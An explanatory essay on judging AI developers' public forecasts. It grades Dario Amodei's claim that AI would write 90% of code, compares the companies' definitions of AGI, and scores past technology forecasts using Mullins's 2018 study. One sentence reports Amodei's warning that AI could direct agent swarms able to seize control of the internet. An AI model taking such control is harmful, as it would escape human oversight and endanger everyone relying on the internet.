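# How reliable AI developers' forecasts are, and what the record of past technology predictions shows

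## What AI developers claim and what it takes to check them

Companies that build artificial intelligence often predict publicly what their next systems will be able to do, who will use them and what will change as a result. The most prominent are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Outsiders cannot inspect unreleased models, so they have few direct ways to test a prediction before its date arrives. They can, however, look at how earlier predictions turned out. Researchers have collected and graded technology forecasts for decades, and some now do the same for statements about AI.

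Several current predictions can soon be checked. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems", with the intellect of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. The same year Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive within the year and would arrive the next year "for sure". Both statements appear in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of such remarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A month later, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with roughly human ability across mental work, would arrive in 2028 or perhaps 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026).

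People act on these dates. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to take its warnings about such AI to lawmakers, and OpenAI wants the law to make companies publicly track their progress toward it. A legislature that accepts a 2028 date has perhaps two sessions to write rules. Investors also risk money on whether the dates are right. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported from the filing that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic had also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036.

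Military planners have already lost money on wrong forecasts. The US Navy cancelled its electromagnetic rail gun in 2021 after fifteen years and about $500 million, although officers and contractors had called the weapon revolutionary (Lin, *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, 2026). Workers have less money at risk and fewer ways to hedge. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic predicts that once AI-written code is as good as human code, "humans will stop writing code entirely" and only review it. Anthropic estimates that AI-written code at its own offices is reaching that level at roughly the present. A student deciding whether to train as a programmer has to guess whether the same is true elsewhere.

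### Forecasts, goals and hedged statements

A *developer claim* is a dated public statement by an AI company or its leaders about what AI systems will do or cause. Many of these claims are not forecasts, so a grader who treats them all alike will produce a meaningless score.

A forecast is a statement of what the speaker believes will happen. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, gave an unusually clear one in 2025, when he put the chance of AGI within three years at 50%. A goal is something the speaker is trying to achieve, and a company can sensibly set one that it expects to miss. A missed goal is therefore weak evidence that anyone believed something false.

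Reporters often blur goals and forecasts. OpenAI first gave its dates in a livestream in October 2025. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the company as tracking toward an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* likewise described OpenAI as "aiming to build" these systems. The Information called the same remarks a "very specific prediction" and wrote that OpenAI "expects" to have them. OpenAI later called the 2026 date a "goal", and in September 2026 it announced that it had reached it, by its own measurements. The 2028 date is also a goal. It is still somewhat informative, because a company that can see its own unreleased models and repeats a target in public presumably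 thinks it has a chance of meeting it, though the wording doesn't indicate how good a chance.

Conditional statements cause a different problem, because they can't be graded if the condition fails. Anthropic wrote that the length of task AI models can complete had been doubling about every four months and had reached twelve hours of skilled human work in early 2026. It added that if the trend held, AI systems in 2027 "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks". Three doublings in a year would turn 12 hours into 96, or a little over two working weeks. But if the doubling slows, the statement is neither right nor wrong. Anthropic does commit itself elsewhere in the same document, where it describes a future in which the trend stalls and says it does not think this likely. A grader can combine the two passages into a forecast, as long as the record states that the grader combined them.

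Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind calculated that a mental task that takes $1 billion of computing today might cost $1,000 in ten years. That is a millionfold fall, or about fourfold every year. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of his essay, bases this on computing power per dollar growing about 1.5 times a year and the efficiency of training algorithms growing three to six times. Even at the low end, these trends multiply to 4.5 times a year, which is enough to produce the fall if both last a decade. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, a Romanian account, rightly calls such figures projections rather than firm predictions.

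Claims that something "could" happen are even harder to check, because almost any outcome is consistent with them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that in six to twelve months AI could be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet, Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Even if the internet is intact in September 2027, Amodei may have been right about what AI was capable of, and only a test of that capability would settle it.

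Product announcements are the easiest claims to set aside. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an Amazon Web Services conference in December 2026 that his company's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. No existing test could disprove this, and he shared the stage with the head of a business that sells access to OpenAI's models.

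### Capability, adoption and effect

Once a statement counts as a forecast, the next step is to identify what kind of claim it is. "A model will be able to write working programs" is a *capability claim*. "Firms will have it write most of their code" is an *adoption claim*, a prediction about use. "Programmers will lose their jobs" is an *effect claim*. A model may gain the ability to write working programs without firms using it for most of their code, and firms may use it that way without programmers losing their jobs.

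Anthropic's published figures show how much capability, adoption and effects can differ even inside one company. On capability, it cites SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix a reported bug in a real codebase. Models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On adoption, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code was also a claim about adoption. Effects are harder to measure. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was a fourfold rise in output, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. None of these figures measures employment, and all of them come from a firm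 that builds the tool and has every reason to use it heavily.

OpenAI's figures have a similar gap. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Yet OpenAI cautions that research progress probably will not keep pace with such measures, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's time and become the bottleneck. For example, if coding filled half of a researcher's week and AI reduced that time to nothing, the researcher could do at most twice as much work.

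The same caution applies to an individual job. A writer at Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, tried to judge how close AI was to taking the writer's own job by considering particular tasks. One was a well-defined software task that would take a person several days, which the writer could compare with measured trends in the length of tasks that models complete. That comparison supports a claim about AI's capability on one task, but an employer deciding whether to keep the writer would also want to know whether AI could do the rest of the job.

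Weapons follow the same pattern. According to Lin, the rail gun fired projectiles at hypersonic speed in tests, but barrel wear and its demand for electrical power helped keep it out of service. Russia has used hypersonic missiles against Ukraine, but without decisive results.

### Records, reference classes and base rates

A *forecast record* is a set of past predictions collected by a stated rule and compared with what happened. A new prediction's *reference class* is the group of past predictions it is compared to, and the *base rate* is the share of that group that came true.

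Suppose a researcher gathers every statement from 2010 to 2015 in which the head of one of five technology firms predicted an advance and gave a year for it. Of the 40 statements, 10 came true on time, so the base rate is 25%. That is a reasonable starting estimate for a new statement of the same sort, before anyone looks at its details. The researcher then finds that 9 of the 25 claims about capabilities came true (36%), but only 1 of the 15 claims about adoption and effects did (7%). Someone judging a new capability claim should probably start from 36%, though that figure rests on fewer cases. Narrowing the class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them, and there is no formula for how narrow it should be.

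A list of famous failed predictions can't be used to estimate how often predictions succeed, because it leaves out how many were made. If a journalist remembered 12 of the 30 failures above and published them, the success rate on the list would be zero, even though the true rate was 25%. The same 12 failures could have come from 400 predictions of which 388 were right, a success rate of 97%. A list of famous successes would be just as misleading in the other direction.

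Lin, for example, chose weapons that illustrate excessive optimism, but his article also describes the precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft that helped the United States win the ground war of 1991 in a hundred hours. Readers can't work out from his examples how often military technologies disappoint.

Live scorecards of AI predictions have a milder version of the problem, which is called *selection bias* because the way predictions got into the record distorts what it appears to show. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". By August 2026 it had settled five of twelve and marked one of the five as a hit, a rate of 20%, but loud predictions are likely to be bolder than quiet ones. The sample is also tiny. Even if the five were a random draw from all AI predictions, a standard 95% confidence interval would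 run from about 0.5% to 72%. *2025 in AI predictions* describes its own list as a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI.

### What the speakers mean by AGI

Two graders can agree on the record and still disagree about whether a claim came true, because the most important terms have no agreed definition. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy, science or security on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because the term describes effects, the evidence for it would appear in economic statistics and laboratories, possibly years after the system itself. Most definitions of AGI concern capabilities instead, and a system could have those capabilities without having such large effects. Altman made a bold claim about capabilities and a modest one about effects in December 2024, when he guessed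 that AGI would come sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less", in an interview that Alex Heath reported for The Verge. Amodei also argued in a 2024 essay that even very powerful AI would run into the limits of the physical world, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

OpenAI alone has used several standards for AGI. Its charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but elsewhere the company has written of systems generally smarter than humans, as the newsletter enlightenedspectator points out. In 2024 the company set out five levels of progress: chatbots, "reasoners", "agents", "innovators" and AI that can do the work of an organisation. It marked none of them as AGI. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, Altman said in January 2025 that one could find people who would call each level AGI,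 and that the term had become "very sloppy".

Anthropic avoids the term "AGI" and speaks of "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets out the fuller definition, which also requires enough computing power to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei has also used a lower bar, "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", and in 2025 he thought AI would quite likely meet it within two or three years.

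| Speaker and term | Threshold | What a grader would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: AGI | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Performance across most kinds of paid work |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Matches or exceeds Nobel winners in most disciplines; works alone for hours, days or weeks | Expert comparisons in many fields, plus long unsupervised projects |
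| Hassabis: AGI | Invents a theory such as relativity from what Einstein knew | A discovery of that rank, with proof that the idea was the machine's |
| Musk: digital superintelligence | Smarter than any human at anything | No remaining mental task at which any person wins |
| Genewein: superintelligence | Consistently beats large teams of specialists at work that takes people years | Comparisons on projects of that length |

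At the end of 2027, a model might be able to carry out three-week software projects alone and beat leading scientists on written problems in most fields, but have never produced a deep new theory and still fail at some puzzles that children solve. It would not meet Musk's or Hassabis's threshold for AGI. Anthropic could fairly argue that it met Anthropic's own, and labour economists would disagree about whether it met the one in OpenAI's charter. Similar disagreement has already occurred. By December 2026, TechRadar noted, many chief executives were suggesting that AGI had arrived, weeks after Hassabis had placed it in 2028 or 2029. Altman's own statements have shifted too. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, June 2026) reported his 2030 forecast and his view that GPT-5 was already smarter than he was. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity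 has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) reported that by late July he was claiming the arrival of the singularity, the point at which machine progress escapes ordinary prediction.

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who compare AI timelines are often talking about different things. His remedy is to name the milestone, such as AI that can fully automate AI research or AI that can do every digital task, and give it a year and a rough probability.

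Checking a developer's claim starts with its wording. Before looking at the outcome, the grader settles what the speaker predicted and what evidence would decide it, because a vague phrase is easy to interpret generously or harshly afterwards. The grader then needs a record of comparable predictions, with one rule for which predictions to include and another for what counts as a success. Few people need to build this record themselves, since graded collections already exist, but they do need to check how the cases in each collection were selected. It is harder to decide whether an old record applies at all, since forecasts about aircraft or housing may be a poor guide to software that improves every few months. The grader should assign a probability to the new claim only after these steps, starting from the base rate and adjusting it for reasons they can state.

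## Turning a developer's statement into a checkable prediction

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he called the prediction "absolutely true", while outside critics called it false. Much of the argument was about whose code he meant and which lines counted.

A grader can avoid most such arguments by doing two things before looking at the outcome. The first is to find the full original wording and note its date and hedges. The second is to write down the scope (whose code), the metric (how to count it), the threshold, the deadline and the source used to judge the result. These written choices are the prediction's *resolution criteria*.

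A grader in March 2025 might have written this criterion for Amodei's claim: "In the month before 10 September 2025, AI wrote at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase, averaged over all teams, according to a figure that Anthropic publishes along with the method used to calculate it." Merged code has been accepted into the company's shared codebase and may go into products. Other criteria would have been just as reasonable, and some would have given a different verdict.

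### The original wording

Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 10 March 2025. In the think tank's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the host asks whether AI will let people do more or leave them on the sofa collecting a basic income. Amodei replied that programming was one of the areas where AI was advancing fastest. He said of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Six months from the event was 10 September 2025, and twelve months was 10 March 2026.

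He added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as they still had this work to do, but he expected AI to eventually take it over too.

"I think we'll be there" expresses a belief that something will probably happen, while "we may be" commits the speaker to very little. A grader can't mark the second statement wrong just because people were still writing some code in March 2026. Elsewhere in the conversation, Amodei gave a confidence of "70 or 80 percent", but that was about models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners arriving in two to four years, so it doesn't apply to the claim about code.

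When a developer doesn't state a probability, the grader has to infer one. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post from October 2025, treats 4.5 months, the middle of Amodei's range, as the point by which he thought his prediction had a 50% chance of coming true. That reading implies he gave it roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six months. A grader who thinks he was nearly sure of the range would put that figure at 90% or more and judge a miss more harshly.

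### Whose code, and how to count it

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. His unqualified phrase "the code" suggests all software, as does his remark that AI would eventually do everything people can in every industry. But just before the prediction he said "what we are finding", which sounds more like a description of his own company's work.

ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* took the broad reading just after the six-month mark and judged the claim nowhere near reality. Its evidence included figures for AI-written code of more than 25% at Google in late 2024 and about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025. The Microsoft figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, had said "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in its repositories, which hold old code as well as new. Amodei was talking about new code only,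 and the two percentages can be very different. If a company has 10 million old lines that people wrote and adds a million new ones, 90% of them by AI, AI has written only about 8% of the total.

Even allowing for this, the prediction almost certainly failed on the broad reading. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, cites a January 2026 study in *Science* of functions written in the Python programming language on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI had written about 29% of the functions from the United States and a smaller share of those from elsewhere.

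More recent evidence about the whole industry is harder to turn into a percentage of code. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with some activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025, but this measure counts a project whether an agent wrote one file or all of them. *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball written three days after the twelve-month mark, guessed that AI might by then be generating 90% or more of all new lines of code, but offered no data.

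Redwood Research chose the narrower reading, which it called charitable, and asked only about Anthropic. A little over seven months after the prediction, it estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the company's merged code. A minority of teams had reached around 90%. If the count included all code that was even slightly useful, such as single-use scripts, Redwood thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. It expected the company to reach 90%, on a reasonable definition, between December 2025 and June 2026 (9 to 15 months after the prediction). These estimates rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them.

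A third possible scope is Anthropic's customers. In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, Amodei said the prediction had also come true at "a number of companies that we work with". He didn't name any of them or give any figures in the exchange that Redwood quotes.

Work saved is a more demanding metric. If AI saved 90% of the work of making software, an engineer could produce ten times as much in the same time. Redwood guessed that having AI write 90% of the code would less than double engineers' productivity. Many people who heard "90% of the code" probably imagined something like a tenfold gain, though Amodei had not predicted one.

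### Anthropic's later figures

Anthropic's staff gave different numbers in the months that followed. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming tool Claude Code, wrote on X that AI was producing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Nolan reported that an Anthropic spokesperson put the figure at 70% to 90% for the whole company and about 90% for Claude Code's own code. The company-wide range is wide, since people would write 30% of the code at one end and 10% at the other.

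Anthropic published the first precise figure in June 2026, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. This doesn't settle whether the company had reached 90%. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders' public estimates of "90% or more" include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. The company calls the 80% figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. For example, if Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines, other tools generated 9 and people typed 9, Claude's share of the lines written by either Claude or people would be 82 out of 91, or 90%.

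Code merged per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024, when people still wrote nearly all of it, so the share written by machines can be roughly estimated. If engineers were typing as much as they had in 2024, their lines would be an eighth of the total, and machines would have written about 88%. If they were typing half as much, machines would have written about 94%. Anthropic may therefore already have passed 90% in May on a generous count, but the published number isn't enough to confirm it.

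Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to the company's filing to sell shares, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If the filing and the June report count code the same way, their figures suggest that Anthropic crossed 90% between May and September 2026. That would be 8 to 12 months after Amodei's six-month deadline, and around or after the end of the period in which Redwood expected it.

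| Reading of "90% of the code" | Evidence closest to the deadline | Verdict at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines, all of Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025 (Redwood Research) | Missed |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Closer to 90% than to 50% (Redwood Research) | Near miss or hit |
| Merged lines, some Anthropic teams | Around 90% on a minority of teams (Redwood Research) | Probably a hit |
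| Anthropic's customers | Amodei's word about unnamed companies | Can't be graded |
| All software | About 29% of US Python functions on GitHub (Nolan) | Missed by a wide margin |
| Work saved | Gain of less than twofold even at 90% (Redwood Research's guess) | Missed, but he did not predict it |

The first row seems fairest. It gives Amodei the benefit of the doubt on scope and uses the usual meaning of how much code an engineer has written. By that standard, he was wrong about the date but right that the share would soon become very large. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

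### Official figures and remarks in interviews

The numbers from the June report and the share filing deserve the most weight. Someone answering a question on stage works from memory and rarely defines terms. In September 2025, for example, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and Redwood suspects that he had only a vague sense of the true share. Colleagues can check a number in a written report before it goes out, and the report has room for a definition that later readers can use. Investors can also sue over materially false statements in a prospectus.

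Redwood Research is willing to believe specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, because they have more safeguards against falsehoods. It puts little trust in Amodei's unscripted remarks, especially when he has a reason to make progress look fast. In October 2025 it was still asking Anthropic to publish the share of its code written by AI in a system card and explain how it had measured that share.

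An official figure can still be hard to interpret. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that outsiders have not verified several of its operating metrics. A high number also helps advertise Claude Code, which Anthropic sells.

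### Why a share of code isn't a gain in productivity

Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines of code a day in 2024. If AI now writes 90 of those lines, its share is 90% and the engineer avoids most of the typing. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 900 more, AI's share is also 90%, but the engineer has saved no time, and any gain depends on what the extra 900 lines are worth.

Daring Fireball suggests that the second case is closer to what has happened, with people perhaps writing about as much code as before while AI produces apps and services that nobody would otherwise have made. Redwood expected much of this additional code to have very low value because AI makes it so easy to produce. Some of it is clearly useful, though. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the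 same work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic presents it as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it would be wrong to count those four years as labour saved.

A commenter on Redwood's post doubted its guess of less than a twofold gain. The commenter argued that good engineering teams check what they merge, so a 90% share with so small a gain would mean that code quality had fallen a lot. Anything under fourfold would have surprised the commenter. Redwood may have guessed too low, since Anthropic's research staff estimated a fourfold gain in March 2026. But the staff were using a much stronger model than those of 2025, and Anthropic itself notes that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

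The volume of code is no better as a measure. The rise per engineer went from eightfold by the second quarter of 2026 to more than 45-fold in the third, according to Business Standard's account of the filing. Engineers are very unlikely to have become five times as productive in one summer. Anthropic may have counted differently, since the first figure describes a typical engineer and the second an average, or its AI agents may have produced far more code.

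People still have to direct and check the work. Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites a company study which found that the company's AI agents spend around 80% of their sessions waiting for a person to respond. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026.

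### How grading goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to quote the prediction without its hedges. Redwood Research notes that people often turn Amodei's "may" about the twelve-month mark into a firm expectation. Critics also left out his statement, in the original conversation, that programmers would still be needed. In September 2025 he complained, fairly, that people thought the prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

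Reports of the outcome lose details in the same way. In June 2026 The Decoder said in a headline that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code, but the article gave the figure as more than 80% of production code. After the share filing, Basu wrote in *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic* that Claude had "contributed 90% of the company's codebase" in September. The filing's figure was for that month's contributions, and the codebase also contains years of earlier work.

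Another mistake is to let the claim change after the event. Amodei first told Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all code at Anthropic, he replied that this was true "on many teams" but not uniformly, which is a much weaker claim. If the teams where AI wrote 90% of the code produced 40% of the company's code, and AI wrote a quarter of the rest, its overall share would be only 51%, close to Redwood's estimate. Critics can change the claim too, for instance by treating a prediction about who writes code as one about who keeps a job.

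Journalists were also wrong to report "absolutely true" as a fact, because it was Amodei's judgment of his own forecast. Redwood mostly blames Amodei for this, since he never clearly corrected the first statement. It was more troubled by his failure to admit that the forecast was wrong than by how bold the forecast was. Anthropic asks the public to trust its warnings about dangerous AI, and those warnings are harder to believe if the company won't concede small errors.

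Outside graders can also have a stake. Redwood's grader had predicted that Amodei would be wrong, and wrote down detailed criteria only after the deadline had passed. Redwood's post is still more useful than Amodei's own verdict, because it explains which code it counts and gives numbers that readers could compare with Anthropic's later figures.

Redwood also worried that its criticism would discourage executives from making specific predictions, so it promised to praise those who make meaningful short-term ones. It suggested some that would be more informative than the share of code written by AI, such as which kinds of software tasks AI will be able to complete alone and how much it will speed up Anthropic's engineers.

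## Compiling and scoring a record of past predictions

Amodei missed one deadline, which is weak evidence about how often AI developers are right. A better estimate requires dozens of predictions, collected without favouring hits or misses. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) describes one of the most fully documented collections of this kind. Carie Mullins, of the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, produced it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how much it could rely on forecasts made ten or more years ahead.

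### From documents to graded forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents before anyone graded the forecasts in them. They included *The Limits to Growth*, a 1964 survey of experts by the RAND Corporation, two NASA studies of future space technology and several United Nations projections. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) said he had looked for authors who tried hard to say which events were likely, and who wrote for demanding readers such as national governments. The record therefore covers serious forecasts, which may be better than typical ones. One document turned out to repeat other people's forecasts, so 16 remained.

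Mullins's team then tried to extract every usable forecast from each document. A forecast was usable if it gave a date at least ten years ahead, had an identifiable method, was worded specifically enough to check, and was old enough to judge. Including every forecast that meets a written rule is tedious, but it stops graders from picking the ones famous for having come true or failed.

Many forecasts used vague words, so the team defined them in a lexicon. "A few" meant three, "several" meant four to ten, and "soon" meant within one to five years. "Significant" growth meant more than 15%, and "substantial" growth meant more than 30%. The team treated "will", "should", "likely" and "probably" alike, as predictions that the event would happen. It excluded statements with "may" or "could" because they commit the writer to no more than about an even chance. Under these rules, the record would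 include Amodei's "I think we'll be there" but not his "we may be in a world".

A lexicon makes graders consistent, but they still can't know what probability a writer had in mind. Someone who wrote "probably" and meant 65% gets the same penalty for a miss as someone who wrote "will" and meant 99%.

The team also split compound sentences into separate forecasts, which can change a score a lot. If a prediction has three parts and two come true, a grader who requires the whole sentence to be right records a miss, while one who splits it records two hits and one miss.

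Researchers looked for at least two independent sources to establish what had happened. They accepted a single source for 15% of the forecasts, usually because one body was the authority on the subject, as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is on crops and diets. A senior analyst then checked each verdict, and if it needed more research, a different person usually did it.

Finally, the team rated how much interpretation each verdict had needed, from 5 (none) to 1 (nothing but interpretation). About 22% of the verdicts needed none and 37% a little, but 41% needed a moderate amount or more. For example, experts in the RAND survey predicted that by 1984 the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament", but soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942. The graders suspected they had misunderstood the forecast, since experts in 1964 presumably knew about bazookas,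 but they could not find a better reading in the text.

### What the missing forecasts could hide

The team extracted 769 forecasts and rejected eight, mostly for vague wording, which left 761. It established the outcome of 435 of these, or 57%. It then dropped 12 with timing errors of more than 23 years and analysed the remaining 423. All 12 were misses, so dropping them helped the forecasters, as Mullins acknowledges, but it raised the hit rate by only about one percentage point.

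The 43% of forecasts without an outcome are a bigger problem. The team left them unverified because it ran out of time or couldn't find enough evidence. Of the 435 forecasts it did verify, 152 were hits, or 35%. The true rate would be 20% (152 of 761) if all the unverified forecasts were misses, and 63% if they were all hits. Neither extreme is likely, but the 35% covers only the forecasts whose outcomes the team could find.

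The unverified forecasts probably did worse than the verified ones. Demographic forecasts, which made up 31% of the verified forecasts, are easy to check because governments count their populations regularly, and fairly easy to get right because populations change slowly. Forecasts of technologies that nobody built are harder to check. If a predicted machine went on sale, a trade journal probably covered it, but if nobody ever made one, there may be no article saying so.

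The highest-scoring document in the study was a 1983 report on the future of farming by the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation. It scored seven out of seven, but the study's accompanying spreadsheet lists 38 usable forecasts from the report, so the perfect score rests on less than a fifth of them.

A grader who can't verify every forecast could draw a random sample of the unverified ones and keep researching those until each has a verdict. Suppose Mullins's team had done this with 40 of its 326 unverified forecasts and found eight hits, or 20%. Applying that rate to all 326 would add about 65 hits, for an overall rate of around 29%. This would take far less work than checking all 326, and it would give a usable estimate instead of a range of 20% to 63%.

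Some of the 423 forecasts also overlap, so the record contains fewer than 423 independent tests. One NASA study predicted that Earth-observing satellites would be able to return at least 10 trillion bits of image data a day in 2000. The record has a separate entry for its prediction that at least one satellite would return data at that rate. Both predictions failed for the same reason. AI developers' claims overlap in the same way, because an executive who expects fast progress may predict better coding, research and robots from that one belief. If the belief is wrong, all three predictions may fail.

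### How close counts as a hit

Predictions rarely come true on exactly the predicted date, so a grader has to decide how much error to allow. The *hit window* is the period around the predicted date in which an event still counts as a hit. Mullins set it at plus or minus 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was a hit if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, that range was the window.

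The team also recorded the *signed timing error*, which is the actual date minus the predicted date. It is positive if the event came later than predicted.

The table below scores four invented forecasts by Mullins's rule and by two simpler ones: whether the event happened by the stated date, and whether it has ever happened.

| Forecast and outcome | Window | Signed timing error | 30% window | Strict deadline | Ever happened |
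|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years ahead; happened three years late | ±3 years | +3 years | Hit | Miss | Hit |
| One year ahead; happened five months late | ±3.6 months | +5 months | Miss | Miss | Hit |
| Ten years ahead; happened four years early | ±3 years | −4 years | Miss | Hit | Hit |
| Ten years ahead; still hasn't happened | ±3 years | None | Miss | Miss | Miss so far |

The 30% rule can count a three-year error on a long-range forecast as a success and a five-month error on a short-range one as a failure. That makes sense for comparing forecasters' skill, because it is harder to date something a decade away. But someone acting on a forecast cares how many months or years off it is. A legislature that prepares for an event three years too soon may waste far more than one that prepares five months too soon.

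A strict deadline suits claims such as "by 2028", while a window around the predicted date suits claims such as "around 2028". Asking whether the event ever happened helps in judging whether a technology was possible, but it favours old predictions, because one from 1964 has had more than sixty years to come true and one from 2024 has had two.

Many claims by AI developers cover a year or less, which makes a proportional window very narrow. The 30% rule allows less than two months of error on a six-month deadline. Amodei gave a range of three to six months, so under Mullins's rules his window would run from 10 June to 10 September 2025. If AI's share of Anthropic's code passed 90% between May and September 2026, as the company's figures suggest, his signed timing error from the middle of the range was about 10 to 14 months. Reporting that error is more informative than recording a "miss",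 which would also describe a prediction that was off by ten years.

Timing errors are also limited because they exist only for events that happened. Suppose four of ten forecasts came true, with errors of −2, 0, +1 and +1 years. The average error is zero, even though the forecasters were far too optimistic, since the other six events never happened. In Mullins's record, only 236 of the 423 events (56%) had happened.

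Reporting both whether and when predicted events happened is useful because different methods may be good at each. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, an earlier study that Mullins co-wrote, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. Forecasts from quantitative methods came closest on the date.

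### Comparing the hit rate with a guess

A hit rate of 35% could be impressive or poor, depending on how easy the forecasts were. Mullins therefore calculated how often an uninformed guess would succeed, assuming that an event was equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year period. The length of that period is the sum of the longest forecast (36 years) and the largest timing error left in the data (23 years).

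For a ten-year forecast, the window covers seven years, the predicted year and three on either side, so a guess would be right 7 times in 59, or 12% of the time. For a 30-year forecast, the window covers 19 years, and a guess would be right 32% of the time. The average across all forecast lengths from one to 36 years is 21%.

In the study, forecasts of more than twenty years succeeded about as often as ten-year ones. That doesn't show that looking further ahead makes no difference to accuracy, because the longer forecasts had much wider windows, which made them easier to get right by luck.

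The 21% figure is also questionable, since it is only one of several defensible estimates. The study excluded forecasts of less than ten years, but the average includes them. Averaging over forecast lengths of 10 to 36 years gives 25%. The calculation also assumes that every event happens at some point in the 59 years. If only 56% of the guessed events happened, as in the actual record, a guess would succeed about 12% of the time.

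The choice affects what the study can conclude about experts. In its main test, 10 of 58 expert forecasts were hits. Someone guessing with a 21% success rate would do that badly or worse about 30% of the time, so the test gives no evidence that the experts were worse than guessing. An appendix table that includes the dropped outliers counts 9 hits out of 61 and puts the same chance at 4%, which would make the experts significantly worse than guessing by the usual 5% standard. But the 4% figure is correct only for a success rate of 25%. At the 21% stated in the table, the chance would be about 15%.

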